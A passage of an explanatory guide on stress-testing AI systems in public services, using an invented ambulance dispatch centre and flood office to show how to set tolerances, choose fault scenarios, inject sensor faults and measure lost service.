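# Annual stress testing of AI systems in public services: sensor failure, data corruption, outages and cyberattack

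## What a stress test is, and how AI fails in public services

Public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort emergency calls, forecast floods, time traffic signals, screen benefit claims and answer questions from the public. In Craighead County, Arkansas, an AI agent nicknamed Lezle answers the non-emergency calls. In almost two months it took close to 5,000 calls and handled more than half without a dispatcher, according to Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*, which draws on local coverage. In the first days, it told some people who called about a car crash to file an accident report online. The line was up and the agent answered, but the answer was wrong, because the county sends an officer to every crash. Words such as "emergency", "breathing" and "fire" send a caller straight to a human dispatcher, but someone who says only that two cars have collided may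 use none of them.

The agent could also stop altogether, which would send its calls back to human dispatchers. Terra Summers, a dispatcher, called the 70 hours of work it saved substantial, because calls generally last no more than five minutes. At that length, 70 hours is at least 840 calls. A shortage of dispatchers can leave callers waiting, as it did in Oakland, California, where no AI was involved. In 2023 more than 123,000 callers there, 40 percent of the year's total, waited at least 40 seconds for an answer, according to Mother Jones' *America's 911 system is facing its own emergency* (2026). Caitlin Ditta, who called that year, was bleeding heavily a few weeks after giving birth. She and her husband dialled repeatedly, and nobody picked up.

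A *stress test* puts a service under severe but plausible conditions, set in advance, to see whether it keeps working and how it recovers. Craighead County, for example, might first set a *tolerance*, the most disruption to the public that it will accept, such as a longest waiting time. (California set Oakland a limit of this kind when it told the city to answer the vast majority of 911 calls within 15 seconds or risk losing funding.) The county would then write a *scenario*, which describes what fails, how badly, for how long and in what order. For instance, the agent might go down at five on a Friday afternoon, during an ice storm, and stay down for six hours. Staff can talk through the scenario without touching the system (a *tabletop exercise*), or cause the failure on purpose and record what the system does (*fault injection*). They can inject the fault into a *replica*, a copy of the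 system that runs on recorded or simulated calls, or run a *live test* on the system that is serving the public at the time. Either way, the county learns about both the software and its *manual fallback*, the way dispatchers deliver the service without the AI.

### Three uses of the name

Bank supervisors made the term "stress test" familiar after the 2008 financial crisis. Their version is a calculation. The supervisor describes a hypothetical deep recession, with figures for conditions such as unemployment and house prices, and the banks or the supervisor work out how much each bank would lose and whether it would have enough capital left.

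In a drill, by contrast, people act out their response to a failure. Nuclear operators, emergency planners and some software companies run drills with real staff and sometimes with real faults. A drill can reveal problems that a calculation would almost certainly miss, such as an emergency phone number that nobody has updated since 2019.

Machine-learning researchers use "stress test" more narrowly. They give a trained model inputs that deliberately differ from the ones it learned on, such as blurred photographs or data on patients from another hospital, and measure how far its accuracy falls. The test doesn't involve staff, phone lines or the public. So a company that tells an agency it has "stress-tested" its product may be telling the truth without having tested what happens to callers when the product is down.

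An agency needs an exercise that combines the written scenario and preset limits of a bank stress test with the hands-on practice of a drill. The machine-learning test is one part of this exercise, useful when the model keeps running but receives bad inputs. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, already applies the term "stress test" to cyber incidents in a handbook for authorities.

Agencies also commission other checks that resemble stress tests. An audit compares records and controls with a standard, so it can confirm that the county has a written plan for an outage without showing that the night shift can carry it out. In a penetration test, hired specialists look for ways into a system and report the holes, but they don't usually examine what happens to callers once an intruder has shut the agent down. A *red team*, a group with authority to attack a system as a real adversary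 would, comes closer to a stress test. A benchmark score is the share of right answers on a fixed set of test items, and it can hide a serious failure. If crashes make up 2 percent of the test calls, an agent that wrongly sends every one of them to the online form still scores 98 percent if it handles all the other calls correctly.

### Where agencies use AI now

The most recent official US count is the inventory of 14 April 2026 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. It lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them. Common types include chatbots, summaries, pattern recognition and predictive models. Some of the newer uses handle steps that people go through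 to get a service. The Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI agents to collect patient information at its virtual contact centre, and in July it awarded the software company Salesforce a contract worth up to $1.6 billion for agents whose tasks will include routing triage cases and verifying benefits, according to ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026).

The total is an imperfect count. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether the rise came from better reporting or from new uses, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA", referring to the large growth in the space agency's own list. The total also undercounts some uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify many uses of off-the-shelf commercial products together instead of listing each one, unless the use is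 "high-impact", the category that must meet minimum risk-management practices. High-impact uses presumably need stress tests most, and FedScoop found that agencies vary substantially in how they disclose them.

A federal inventory also doesn't cover the counties and cities that answer emergency calls. *Survey* (Carey, 2026) summarises a survey of 740 emergency-communications professionals, which found that 42 percent of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. "Evaluating" may mean little more than a sales demonstration, so the share with AI in daily service must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. Respondents thought AI should start with routine work such as transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, the last of which Lezle handles.

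### Why AI needs a test of its own

Most software fails visibly. Police1's *Calif. dispatch center forced to reroute calls amid technical issues* (2026) recounts that Oakland's dispatch system displayed an error message when it froze in October 2026, and that the center also lost its phone lines and internet. Dispatchers knew at once that something was wrong and rerouted the calls. A machine-learning system can instead fail silently, giving wrong answers that look normal. *Robust AI*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine-learning systems, describes how such a *silent failure* can begin in the computing systems beneath the model. Facebook ran software that checked the size of each compressed file before opening it. A fault occasionally returned a size of zero for an intact file, and entries went missing from the resulting database. Engineers struggled to find the cause because the same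 computation often gave the right size. A model that learned from those records, or used them to answer questions, could not have detected that any were missing.

Models are also poor at detecting when conditions differ from those in their training data. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a US National Academies report for the Air Force, gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather. The model will be inaccurate in the cold, and it cannot reliably detect that the cold is the reason. Slow changes cause similar problems, and so can an update to a sensor's software.

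Careful testing before purchase may not weed out fragile models. The best-known evidence is a study by D'Amour, Heller, Moldovan and colleagues (2020), *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The researchers, most of them at Google, trained the same image-recognition model 50 times and changed only the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the model's starting values. The 50 versions scored almost identically on ordinary test photographs, but their scores varied much more on degraded photographs, such as pixelated ones. Models that grade eye scans for diabetic damage behaved similarly when the scans came from a type of camera absent from the training data. The problem is called *underspecification* because the training data and the test score leave open many different solutions that score equally well, and chance determines which one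 the training produces.

A later study, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2021), compared large numbers of models on familiar and unfamiliar data and found that the two scores usually rise together, often in something close to a straight line. An agency choosing between models should therefore look at their scores on familiar data. But the pattern weakened for some kinds of artificially corrupted image and for tissue slides from hospitals outside the training set. The models in both studies are long out of date, but an agency still cannot tell from the score alone whether its own service is one of the exceptions.

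Dependence on shared suppliers is a separate problem that improving the model cannot fix. A *provider* is the company that supplies the AI model or the computing service on which an agency's system runs, and many agencies may share one. In February 2017 an engineer at Amazon Web Services mistyped a command during routine maintenance and shut down servers for about four hours; *Robust AI* notes that Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, stopped responding. Governments also build shared services of their own. The Census Bureau, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration run queries through USAi, a service of the General Services Administration, according to ExecutiveGov's *CBP, Commerce Apply AI to Advance IT Modernization* (2026). A *common-cause failure* occurs when one event disables several parts at once, which can include a part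 and its backup. An agency would have one if its public chatbot and the tool its staff use to look up the rules ran on the same model and that model failed. Dependence can also go both ways. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing* that AI helps to manage the power grid and communications networks, while its data centers need both.

Staff also lose practice at work that AI has taken over, and there may not be enough of them left to take it back. For example, a fallback plan that assumes thirty trained clerks is of little use to an office that now employs twelve. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

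### Four kinds of fault

A yearly test has to cover four kinds of fault. In a sensor failure, a sensor such as a river gauge or traffic camera stops working, drifts or sends meaningless data. In data corruption, the records the system learns from or works with are wrong, incomplete or out of date. In an outage, the AI itself becomes unavailable, or it loses the power, network or provider it runs on. In a cyberattack, someone tries to stop the system, steer its answers or extract the information it holds.

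The categories overlap. The National Academies committee included both deliberate and accidental causes in its definition of "AI corruption", which makes sense because a flood model loses the same reading whether ice or a vandal broke the gauge. One kind of fault can also cause another, as when an attack leads to an outage. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which serves around 20 million people, announced that it had detected an intrusion on 26 November 2026 and then taken online services down as a precaution (DWP, 2026).

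No account of that incident points to an AI failure, but it shows that a fallback has to cover more than payments. Regular pensions and benefits went out as normal. But Jacob Dwight, a 21-year-old from Stockport, could not log in to explain a missed meeting and feared losing a quarter of his income, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack*. DWP put extra staff on urgent telephone enquiries but kept its helplines to their usual hours and closed them at the weekend. It also promised not to penalise people who missed appointments because of the attack. If a test had measured only whether payments went out, the department would have passed despite problems like Dwight's.

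Ten days before the attack, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) criticised British emergency plans for treating crises one at a time, when several may happen at once or trigger one another. The committee proposed legally requiring public and private organisations to run routine stress-testing exercises (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). The proposal concerns resilience in general, not AI specifically.

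### The outages of November 2026

A more direct call for testing came the same month from the United States, after a series of technical failures. Microsoft's email service went down on 12 November, a technical fault halted departures at airports nationwide on the 13th, and banks and United Airlines had trouble on the 16th. Officials told Congress that they had found no evidence that the failures were connected or part of a coordinated attack. Dalia Al-Aqidi, a senior fellow at the Center for Security Policy, a Washington think tank, argued in a newspaper column that governments should test what happens when AI fails before they use it in public services. She asked whether a patient could still make an appointment if an AI booking system went offline, and whether a person whose application the software had wrongly rejected could reach someone with the authority to reverse the decision. This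 is one columnist's opinion, not an official position, but both questions would make good test scenarios, and agencies are more likely to forget the second.

Her argument doesn't depend on outages becoming more common. According to MeriTalk (2026), Rob Karas, an official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said on 18 November that his team had compared the recent network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them only "up a little bit". He gave no figures, and he set the grounded flights and the Microsoft failure apart as "big events", which a simple count would not do. An outage count also includes only services that stop, so it would miss the calls from the crash callers in Craighead County, who reached a working line and got an answer.

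## Designing the exercise: the service, the limits, the scenarios and the test site

A test has to cover the whole service to catch failures like the one in Craighead County, where the service is getting the right help to anyone who calls the non-emergency number. An agency should therefore start by choosing a service, then map what it depends on, set a tolerance for disruption, write scenarios and decide where to run them. Before causing a fault, the agency should brief its staff and decide what would make it stop the test.

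ENISA's *Handbook for Cyber Stress Tests* (2025) divides a similar process into five steps. An authority first decides which organisations and risks to cover. It then designs the test by choosing a method, refining the scenarios and picking the measures. The organisations carry out the test, the authority analyses the results for gaps, and it then issues recommendations and checks on progress. ENISA wrote the handbook for national authorities that oversee organisations such as hospitals and power companies. An agency that tests its own service can use the same steps, but it needs more detail on how to choose scenarios and cause faults safely.

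This section uses the example of an invented ambulance dispatch centre that takes 60 calls an hour. Its AI assistant transcribes each call, suggests how urgent it is and recommends an ambulance. Staff can handle 80 calls an hour with the assistant but only 45 without it, so callers start to queue when it stops. The centre's tolerance is a five-minute wait.

### The service and what it depends on

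Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has worked out much of this for financial firms. *Operational resilience*, the PRA's statement of what it expects from them, defines a service as something that delivers a specific outcome to an identifiable user outside the firm. Payroll doesn't qualify, but if a service cannot run without it, the firm includes payroll when mapping what that service depends on. By this definition, the dispatch centre's service is sending the right ambulance to people who call, and the AI assistant is one of the things that service depends on.

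The PRA expects each firm to keep a fairly short list of important services. An agency with a dozen uses of AI could start with the ones whose failure would hurt people soonest. *The ENISA Cybersecurity Exercise Methodology* (Zacharis, Sarri and colleagues, 2026) suggests testing two or three critical processes in one exercise, because trying to test everything spreads the effort too thin. It also warns that leaving out key suppliers can produce "false confidence".

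The dispatch centre can draw the map by following one call from the first ring to the ambulance's arrival and writing down what has to work at each step. It can then check its list against the PRA's categories, which are people, processes, technology, facilities and information, including anything a supplier provides. Suppose the list has six dependencies: the phone network, the ambulances' reported positions, the address records, the AI provider, electricity and the call-takers.

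The next step is to identify what each of the six itself depends on. The AI provider may rent its servers from a cloud company that also hosts the phone system, so one failure could disable both the AI and the phones. The manual fallback's dependencies need mapping too, because the night shift can't use paper triage cards kept in an office it can't open.

The PRA wants firms to update their maps at least once a year, and sooner after a significant change. For an AI service, a new version of the provider's model should count as a significant change, even if the agency has changed nothing.

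### The tolerance

A tolerance in the PRA's sense always includes a length of time. A firm can add other measures, such as how long the service may run below a certain percentage of normal capacity. To set the time limit, the firm can imagine the service down for a given time, judge the harm, and lengthen the time until the harm becomes unacceptable. The limit doesn't depend on the cause or probability of the disruption. A caller with a stroke suffers the same harm from a long wait whether a flood or a mistyped command caused it, and a manager can't justify a looser limit by arguing that the failure will never happen.

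The limit also has to hold at peak times, so five minutes is the longest wait the invented centre will accept on its worst day. California required a much shorter 15 seconds of Oakland, but that limit covers the vast majority of calls on ordinary days.

But a limit on waiting time cannot catch wrong answers. Every caller may get through in seconds even if the assistant ranks heart attacks as routine. The PRA treats a service that keeps running without enough integrity as outside its tolerance. The dispatch centre could add a second limit, such as ten minutes between the assistant's first dangerous ranking and the moment staff stop using it. The PRA also accepts that continuing a service can do more harm than suspending it, for instance when a firm can't trust its data. So the centre needs to decide in advance who may turn the assistant off, even though turning it off will lengthen the queue.

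Tests can help set the tolerance as well as check it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, reviewed firms' yearly self-assessments in 2026. *UK Operational Resilience Rules* (2026), by the law firm Covington, reports that the stronger firms had documented how they set their tolerances, used scenario tests to inform them and reviewed them regularly. *UK FCA findings from multi-firm review on operational resilience* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, reports that the FCA still wanted firms to be able to identify the point at which consumers come to harm.

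An obvious abuse of this practice would be to raise the tolerance from five minutes to six because the centre failed its test at five. New evidence about how waiting affects callers would be a good reason to change the limit.

### From 72 scenarios to eight

Planners who write scenarios from memory tend to write about the last thing that went wrong. A grid is more systematic. Each dependency can be absent, wrong, late or hostile, where "hostile" means that someone is using it to do harm. The dispatch centre's grid might look like this:

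| Dependency | Absent | Wrong | Late | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone network | No calls arrive | Calls go to another centre | Calls take a minute to connect | Bogus calls fill the lines |
| Ambulance positions | The map is blank | An ambulance appears in the wrong town | Positions are ten minutes old | An intruder sends false positions |
| Address records | Address search fails | A street name leads to the wrong village | A new housing estate is missing | An intruder alters addresses |
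| AI provider | The assistant stops | It ranks urgent calls too low | Its advice arrives after a minute | Callers use phrases that raise their rank |
| Electricity | The power fails | Voltage dips restart the computers | The generator starts late | Someone cuts the supply |
| Call-takers | A third of the shift is ill | New staff follow old instructions | The relief shift is stuck in snow | An employee alters records |

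Each of the 24 cells can be mild, severe or extreme, which makes 72 cases. The PRA suggests raising the severity by taking away more resources or by taking one away for longer. If the assistant stops, a mild case might last half an hour on a quiet night with a full shift, a severe one three hours on a Friday evening, and an extreme one twelve hours on New Year's Eve with a third of the staff ill.

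ENISA also uses three stress levels, and in its sample test for hospitals each level builds on the one before. At level 1, a phishing email carries malicious software to back-office staff. At level 2, the attackers try to infect other computers, and at level 3 they try to reach medical devices. The hospital lists its defences at each level and then has to assume that they failed. Otherwise, a respondent could end the test at level 1 by answering that the email filter would catch the message.

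Seventy-two tests a year is too many to run, but the centre can treat the three severities as stages of one exercise, starting with the mild case and making it worse until the service exceeds its tolerance. This leaves 24 cases and also shows where the service breaks.

The centre can then merge cases in which staff would see and have to do much the same things. If the map shows an ambulance in the wrong place, staff need to make the same radio check whether the position is mistaken, out of date or faked. All four electrical cases mean a loss of power. Merging leaves 14 cases: two each for the phone network, the ambulance positions and the address records, four for the AI provider, one for electricity and three for the call-takers. The team that plans the cyberattack test should go back to the full grid, because merging can hide differences between causes. An intruder who fakes positions may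 also interfere with the radio, whereas a faulty sensor won't.

The final cut takes judgement. The PRA advises firms not to spend much time on how likely each incident is, since a tolerance already assumes that disruption will happen. A better guide is how much harm a case could do and how little the centre knows about its own response. On that basis it might choose six cases this year:

- ambulance positions are wrong
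- address records are wrong
- the assistant stops
- the assistant ranks urgent calls too low
- callers learn phrases that raise their rank
- bogus calls fill the lines

The seventh exercise combines several faults. Choosing two of the six dependencies and one condition for each gives 240 possible pairs, even ignoring severity, which is too many for the centre to test individually. A more sensible approach is to pick an event that would plausibly cause several failures together. For example, a winter storm cuts the power, keeps a third of the call-takers at home and breaks the connection to the AI provider. If capacity falls in proportion to staff, the centre can handle 30 calls an hour, half of what it normally receives. The storm also covers two of the remaining cases, the power failure and the missing staff, which leaves six for the following year. The stopped assistant is probably still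 worth repeating every year, because some call-takers leave and others forget what they practised.

The eighth is a *reverse stress test*, which starts from a collapse and works back to its causes. The planners assume that callers have been waiting for half an hour and that nobody knows where the ambulances are, then ask what could have caused this. With the assistant working, calls would have to stay above 80 an hour, a third more than normal, which could happen in a heatwave. Without the assistant, anything above 45 an hour would be enough. Losing the ambulance map as well takes a second failure, or a single failure that disables both systems, so someone has to check whether the assistant and the map share a network cable or install updates on the same night.

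The PRA asks for something close to a reverse stress test when it tells firms to include scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance. It doesn't require firms to withstand conditions that are beyond severe or implausible, but senior managers have to judge whether a failure is acceptable and explain why. A reverse stress test therefore has no pass mark. It produces a list of ways to fail, some of which may be cheap to fix.

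### Where to run it

The cheapest test is a questionnaire, and ENISA's stress tests mostly take this form. In these "desktop-based" tests, as ENISA calls them, each organisation answers technical questions about a scenario in its own time, without a live simulation. Questionnaires can also reveal shared dependencies that a single agency's drill would miss. For example, an authority that puts the same scenario to fifty hospitals may find that most of them rely on the same supplier.

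But the answers show only what the respondents believe. In ENISA's sample, hospitals rate the risk to patient care from 1 to 10 and state how fast they could restore their systems. A hospital that has never tried a full restoration can still write "four hours". ENISA also suggests asking whether manual procedures exist for treating patients when devices fail, and a hospital can truthfully answer yes even if its night nurses can't follow them. The method works worst for silent failures, because respondents can't report a fault they haven't noticed. ENISA's measures do make the answers easier to compare, and ENISA argues that they make stress tests more objective than audits, but the answers can still be guesses.

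Two of ENISA's case studies illustrate the difficulty. In 2024, the European Central Bank tested 109 banks on a scenario in which their main core system was compromised, and required 28 of them to carry out an actual IT recovery and prove that it had worked. Belgium's energy authority sent operators an open-ended questionnaire, but some were reluctant to share detailed security plans, which made the data shallower.

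A tabletop exercise costs little more and brings the people involved together. The facilitator announces that it is ten past six and the assistant has stopped, then asks who decides to switch to paper. If two people claim the decision, or nobody does, the centre has learned in an afternoon that responsibility for it is unclear. However, a discussion can't show how many calls an hour the staff can handle on paper, and participants easily assume that supplies such as printer toner are in place.

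The centre can cause real faults on a replica, such as freezing the ambulance positions or making the assistant rank chest pain as routine, and see whether trained staff notice. Building the replica and keeping it current is expensive, but an outdated copy wouldn't test the system now in use. Recorded callers can't answer follow-up questions, so colleagues have to play some of the callers. The replica also needs to be completely separate from the real system, or a simulated call could send out a real ambulance.

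Only a live test includes the dependencies that people forgot to map, but it involves real callers who never agreed to take part. The PRA allows live tests but says they should not pose a material risk of causing a disruption.

| Where | Cost | Realism | Risk to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Low: staff time | Low: beliefs and estimates | Almost none |
| Tabletop exercise | Low to moderate: a few hours, plus weeks of planning | Moderate for decisions, low for technology | Almost none, if enough staff stay at their desks |
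| Replica | High: a copy to build and maintain | High for technology, moderate for callers and staff | Low, if the copy is separate |
| Live test | High: long planning and extra staff on standby | Highest, for the conditions at that hour | Real: longer waits or wrong help |

The centre can choose between a replica and a live test by asking whether it could reverse the fault at once and absorb the effects in the meantime. Suppose 30 calls an hour come in at four in the morning, and staff can handle 45 without the assistant. Switching it off then should not make anyone wait much longer than usual. The same test on a Friday evening would create a queue, so the centre can run the Friday volume on the replica instead. The two tests together still leave some doubt about how the service would cope on a real Friday.

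The centre should never feed false rankings into real calls. If staff failed to notice them, the test would reveal a serious weakness, but someone could die as a result.

Of this year's eight exercises, the four involving wrong or manipulated information belong on the replica. The exercise in which the assistant stops also belongs there, followed by a live test on a quiet night once staff have coped on the replica. A tabletop exercise suits the reverse stress test and the bogus calls, which involve the phone company. The storm exercise could begin as a discussion and move to the replica the following month.

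Planning takes longer than the exercises do. Zacharis and colleagues allow four to eight weeks to plan a tabletop exercise, which then lasts two to eight hours, and at least 32 weeks for a full operational exercise of a day or more. They also offer a formula for the planning time in months:

T = 6 + (D × C × S) / E

D is the length of the exercise in days, C its complexity from 1 to 5, S the number of main groups involved and E the planning team's experience from 1 to 5. A two-day national exercise of the highest complexity, with five groups and a team of mid-level experience, takes about 23 months to plan, which is too long for a yearly event. A one-day exercise with three groups and the same team takes 11 months.

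The formula gives at least six months even for a short tabletop exercise, which contradicts the source's own figure of four to eight weeks. It was meant mainly for national and sector-wide exercises. A single dispatch centre can probably plan faster, especially if it reuses the same map, tolerance and replica for all eight exercises.

### Briefing, stopping and running

Participants need a written guide to the purpose of the exercise, their roles, the schedule and the boundaries. For example, Zacharis and colleagues suggest banning contact with real outside organisations, which keeps a simulated emergency from leading to a real police call. The centre should tell staff that an exercise is coming and how to tell exercise calls from real ones, but not which fault to expect. If staff know that the map will freeze at two o'clock, the exercise can't measure how long they would take to notice an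 unexpected failure.

The planners work from a timed list of events that sets out what each participant will learn, when, and by what channel. A dry run, in which the messages go only to the planners, catches mistakes in the list. During the exercise, observers record what people do and do not intervene, even when participants make mistakes. This is safe in a simulation, but in a live test a mistake could leave a real patient without an ambulance. One person who has no part in the scoring should therefore have the authority to end a live test at any time.

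That person also needs stop conditions, written in advance and mostly as numbers. For the test at four in the morning, these might be a caller who has waited two minutes, a rate above 40 calls an hour, or any accident with many casualties. The stop conditions have to be stricter than the tolerance because stopping takes time. If the assistant takes two minutes to restart, a caller who has waited four minutes will pass the five-minute tolerance before it is running again. Staff should practise switching the assistant back on before anyone switches it off.

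### What to record

ENISA gives *time to detect* and *time to recover* as examples of measures. Both depend on when the clock starts, so the agency should record the starting point it uses. Suppose the replica's ambulance positions freeze at 14:00, a call-taker notices at 14:25, and normal service returns at 15:45. The time to detect is 25 minutes. The time to recover is 105 minutes if the centre counts from the fault, but 80 if it counts from detection. In a real silent failure, the starting time is often unknown. One of the main advantages of fault injection is that planners know exactly when the fault began.

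Neither measure captures how much service the public lost in the meantime. For this the agency can borrow a method from earthquake engineering. In 2003 Michel Bruneau and colleagues suggested plotting a system's performance over time, from 0 to 100 percent, and measuring the area between normal performance and the actual curve. After an earthquake, performance drops suddenly and climbs back slowly, so the missing area looks roughly like a triangle. Engineers call it the "resilience triangle", and SEAOC, an association of structural engineers in California, uses it to describe how whole communities recover. *Lost service* is this area:

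L = ∫ [N(t) − A(t)] dt

N(t) is normal performance at time t, A(t) is actual performance, and the integral runs from the start of the fault to full recovery. If performance drops to 40 percent of normal and climbs back steadily over ten hours, the loss is ½ × 60 percent × 10 hours, or three hours of normal service.

The result depends on what counts as performance. If the dispatch centre counts every call it answers, it can make up for a bad hour by working through the queue in the next one, and the measured loss may fall to zero even though some callers waited far too long. It should count only the calls that it answers within five minutes and ranks correctly. If the assistant ranks three of the 60 calls each hour too low for eight hours and nobody notices, the phone statistics will look normal, but the loss by this stricter measure will be 24 calls.

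Very different failures can also produce the same total. A complete stop for one hour and a 10 percent shortfall for ten hours both lose 60 calls. A caller who gives up and tries again will probably get through during the shortfall, but nobody gets through during the stop. The centre should therefore record the longest wait next to the total. It also needs a list of the individual calls it lost, because two of the 24 may have been about heart attacks.

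## Testing against sensor failure

Sensors are a good place to start injecting faults because an agency usually has years of recorded readings and can damage a copy of them without touching the equipment. In an invented example, a county flood office uses an AI model to forecast the river level in a town six hours ahead. The model uses four river gauges that report every 15 minutes, ten rain gauges and a weather forecast. The office's tolerance is an average error of 30 centimetres at the flood's peak, because with a larger error, water could top a wall that staff expected to hold.

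### Six kinds of fault

A well-designed system detects a bad sensor and switches to another source if it has one. It then widens the range of levels it forecasts to reflect the lost information, and hands the decision to a person if the range becomes too wide to be useful. Each kind of fault can interrupt this sequence differently.

| Fault | How to simulate it from recorded readings | Sound response | Silent failure |
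|---|---|---|---|
| No reading | Delete a stretch of readings | Mark the gap and use a nearby gauge | Software fills the gap with a normal-looking number |
| Frozen reading | Repeat one value from a chosen moment | Raise an alarm when neighbouring gauges move and this one doesn't | The forecast shows a calm river during a flood |
| Slow drift | Add an error that grows by, say, 1 cm a day | Compare the gauge with its neighbours and with a hand measurement | Each reading fits the one before it |
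| Noise | Add random errors and a few large spikes | Average several readings and widen the range | The model treats a spike as a real surge |
| Delay | Make every reading arrive an hour or more late | Check when the gauge took the reading | The model treats an old level as the current one |
| Several sensors lost together | Delete every gauge on one power line or phone mast | Widen the range sharply or hand over to staff | The model fills in a whole valley from one surviving gauge |

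Even a missing reading, the simplest of these faults, can go unnoticed. Neural networks handle gaps poorly, so engineers often fill them with zeros. They also commonly rescale the inputs so that the average is zero. If the flood office does both, a gauge that the flood has swept away will give the model the same input as a river at its usual height. According to *GeoMAE* (2025), which proposes a forecasting method for incomplete data, training with zeros in the gaps works only when few readings are missing and the share missing in use matches the share missing in training. A common remedy is to give the model a second input that marks each reading as present or absent.

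Some models can leave gaps in sensor data out of the calculation. *Fault-tolerant shallow recurrent decoders for sparse sensing with missing sensor measurements* (2026) describes a fixed rule that excludes any moment without sensor values. It also describes a learned version that adapts to different patterns of gaps but does not guarantee that they are excluded, so an agency using it would have to test whether the gaps still affect the answer.

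The right check for a gauge stuck on one reading depends on the weather. In a dry August, a river may stay at one level for days, so an alarm that goes off whenever a value repeats would be useless. Freezing the gauge's reading in August also tests almost nothing, because the correct reading may barely change. The planners should freeze it just before the river rises.

Noise can cause harm almost immediately. *Robust AI* describes the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in 1999, after its software treated vibrations from the opening of its landing legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines. Delayed readings cause harm when conditions change quickly. If the river rises 20 centimetres an hour, a reading two hours old is 40 centimetres too low. Software can't detect the delay if it timestamps each reading on arrival instead of using the time the gauge took it.

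An intruder could produce any of these faults on purpose and would also choose the worst moment, which calls for a separate test.

### Running the test

The office begins by running the model on a replica with recordings of, say, 20 past floods, and notes the forecast errors and the number of alarms as a baseline. The recordings need checking beforehand, because some of the sensors may already have been faulty. *SPR781 Adaptive Responsive Signal*, a study for Oregon's transport department, found performance problems in more than half of the inductive loops, which are coils of wire under the road that detect vehicles. The sample was small (40 loops, according to Northern Arizona University), but the study recommended continual monitoring of detectors whatever technology an agency chooses.

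Next, the office injects one fault into the same recordings at rising severity. Suppose the gauge nearest the town has drifted and now reads too low. The results, also invented, might look like this:

| Gauge reads too low by | Average forecast error at the peak | Time until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 12 cm | No alarm |
| 10 cm | 15 cm | No alarm |
| 20 cm | 21 cm | No alarm |
| 40 cm | 34 cm | 9 hours |
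| 80 cm | 61 cm | 1 hour |

The model starts to exceed the tolerance between 20 and 40 centimetres, and further runs at 25, 30 and 35 would locate the point more closely. The 40-centimetre fault is probably the most dangerous in the table, even though the forecast is much worse at 80 centimetres. With the 80-centimetre fault, the alarm goes off after an hour and leaves staff five hours to act, whereas at 40 centimetres it goes off three hours after the peak. A test that used only the most extreme fault would have missed the danger at 40 centimetres.

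A more sensitive alarm would catch smaller errors, but it would also go off more often when nothing is wrong. Four gauges reporting every 15 minutes produce 384 readings a day. If the alarm wrongly rejects 1 percent of them, it goes off about four times a day, and staff will soon ignore it. The office therefore has to count the alarms on the undamaged recordings too, and repeat the count whenever someone adjusts the alarm.

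Testers should also start each fault at several points in time. They should repeat runs with random faults such as noise, since a single draw may affect a gauge that hardly matters.

### A score from image recognition

Raising the severity in steps became standard practice in machine learning through Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich's *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They damaged a standard set of test photographs in 15 ways, such as blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five severities. For each kind of damage they calculated a *corruption error*:

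CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (B₁ + B₂ + B₃ + B₄ + B₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities, and B₁ to B₅ are those of AlexNet, a 2012 network used as the baseline. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some kinds of damage being more difficult than others. The average over all 15 kinds is the *mean corruption error*.

Suppose a model gets 10, 15, 25, 40 and 60 percent of the photographs wrong as the blur increases, and AlexNet gets 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 percent wrong. The sums are 150 and 300, so the corruption error is 50 percent. But the model may have been more accurate before any blur was added. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which first subtracts each network's error on undamaged photographs from its error at each blur level. If the errors on undamaged photographs are 5 and 30 percent, the result is (150 − 25) / (300 − 150),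 or 83 percent. This means that blur adds almost as many mistakes to the model's total as to AlexNet's, even though the model makes half as many mistakes overall.

A flood office could use the same fraction, with its manual forecast in place of AlexNet. It would still need the five separate figures, because a sum doesn't show at which step performance collapses. In the example, the model's error rate rises from 10 percent to 60 percent, and a service with a tolerance of 30 percent would fail at the fourth step.

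Researchers still use the 15 kinds of damage to test driving software, including models that label every pixel of a street scene as, for example, road, car or pedestrian. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested such models only at the third severity level, because earlier work had found the first too weak and the fifth too strong. They recorded each model's average score across the 15 kinds and its worst score on any one of them. The worst score seems more useful for a public service, because a traffic camera has to work in fog as well as in snow.

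### Flood forecasts without weather data

Flood models depend on weather data from other organisations. Google's flood forecasting system uses four weather products from four providers, any of which may not arrive in time, according to *How to deal with missing input data* (Gauch, Kratzert and colleagues, 2025). Models of this type typically take in the past 365 days of weather, so one missing day stays in the input for a year, and a model that can't handle gaps will fail on every day of that year.

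Gauch and colleagues trained models on 531 US river basins with three weather products, then removed data in two ways. In the first experiment, each product had the same chance of being missing on any given day, which they raised from 0 to 60 percent in steps of ten points. In the second, one or two of the products were missing throughout. The researchers compared three ways of coping:

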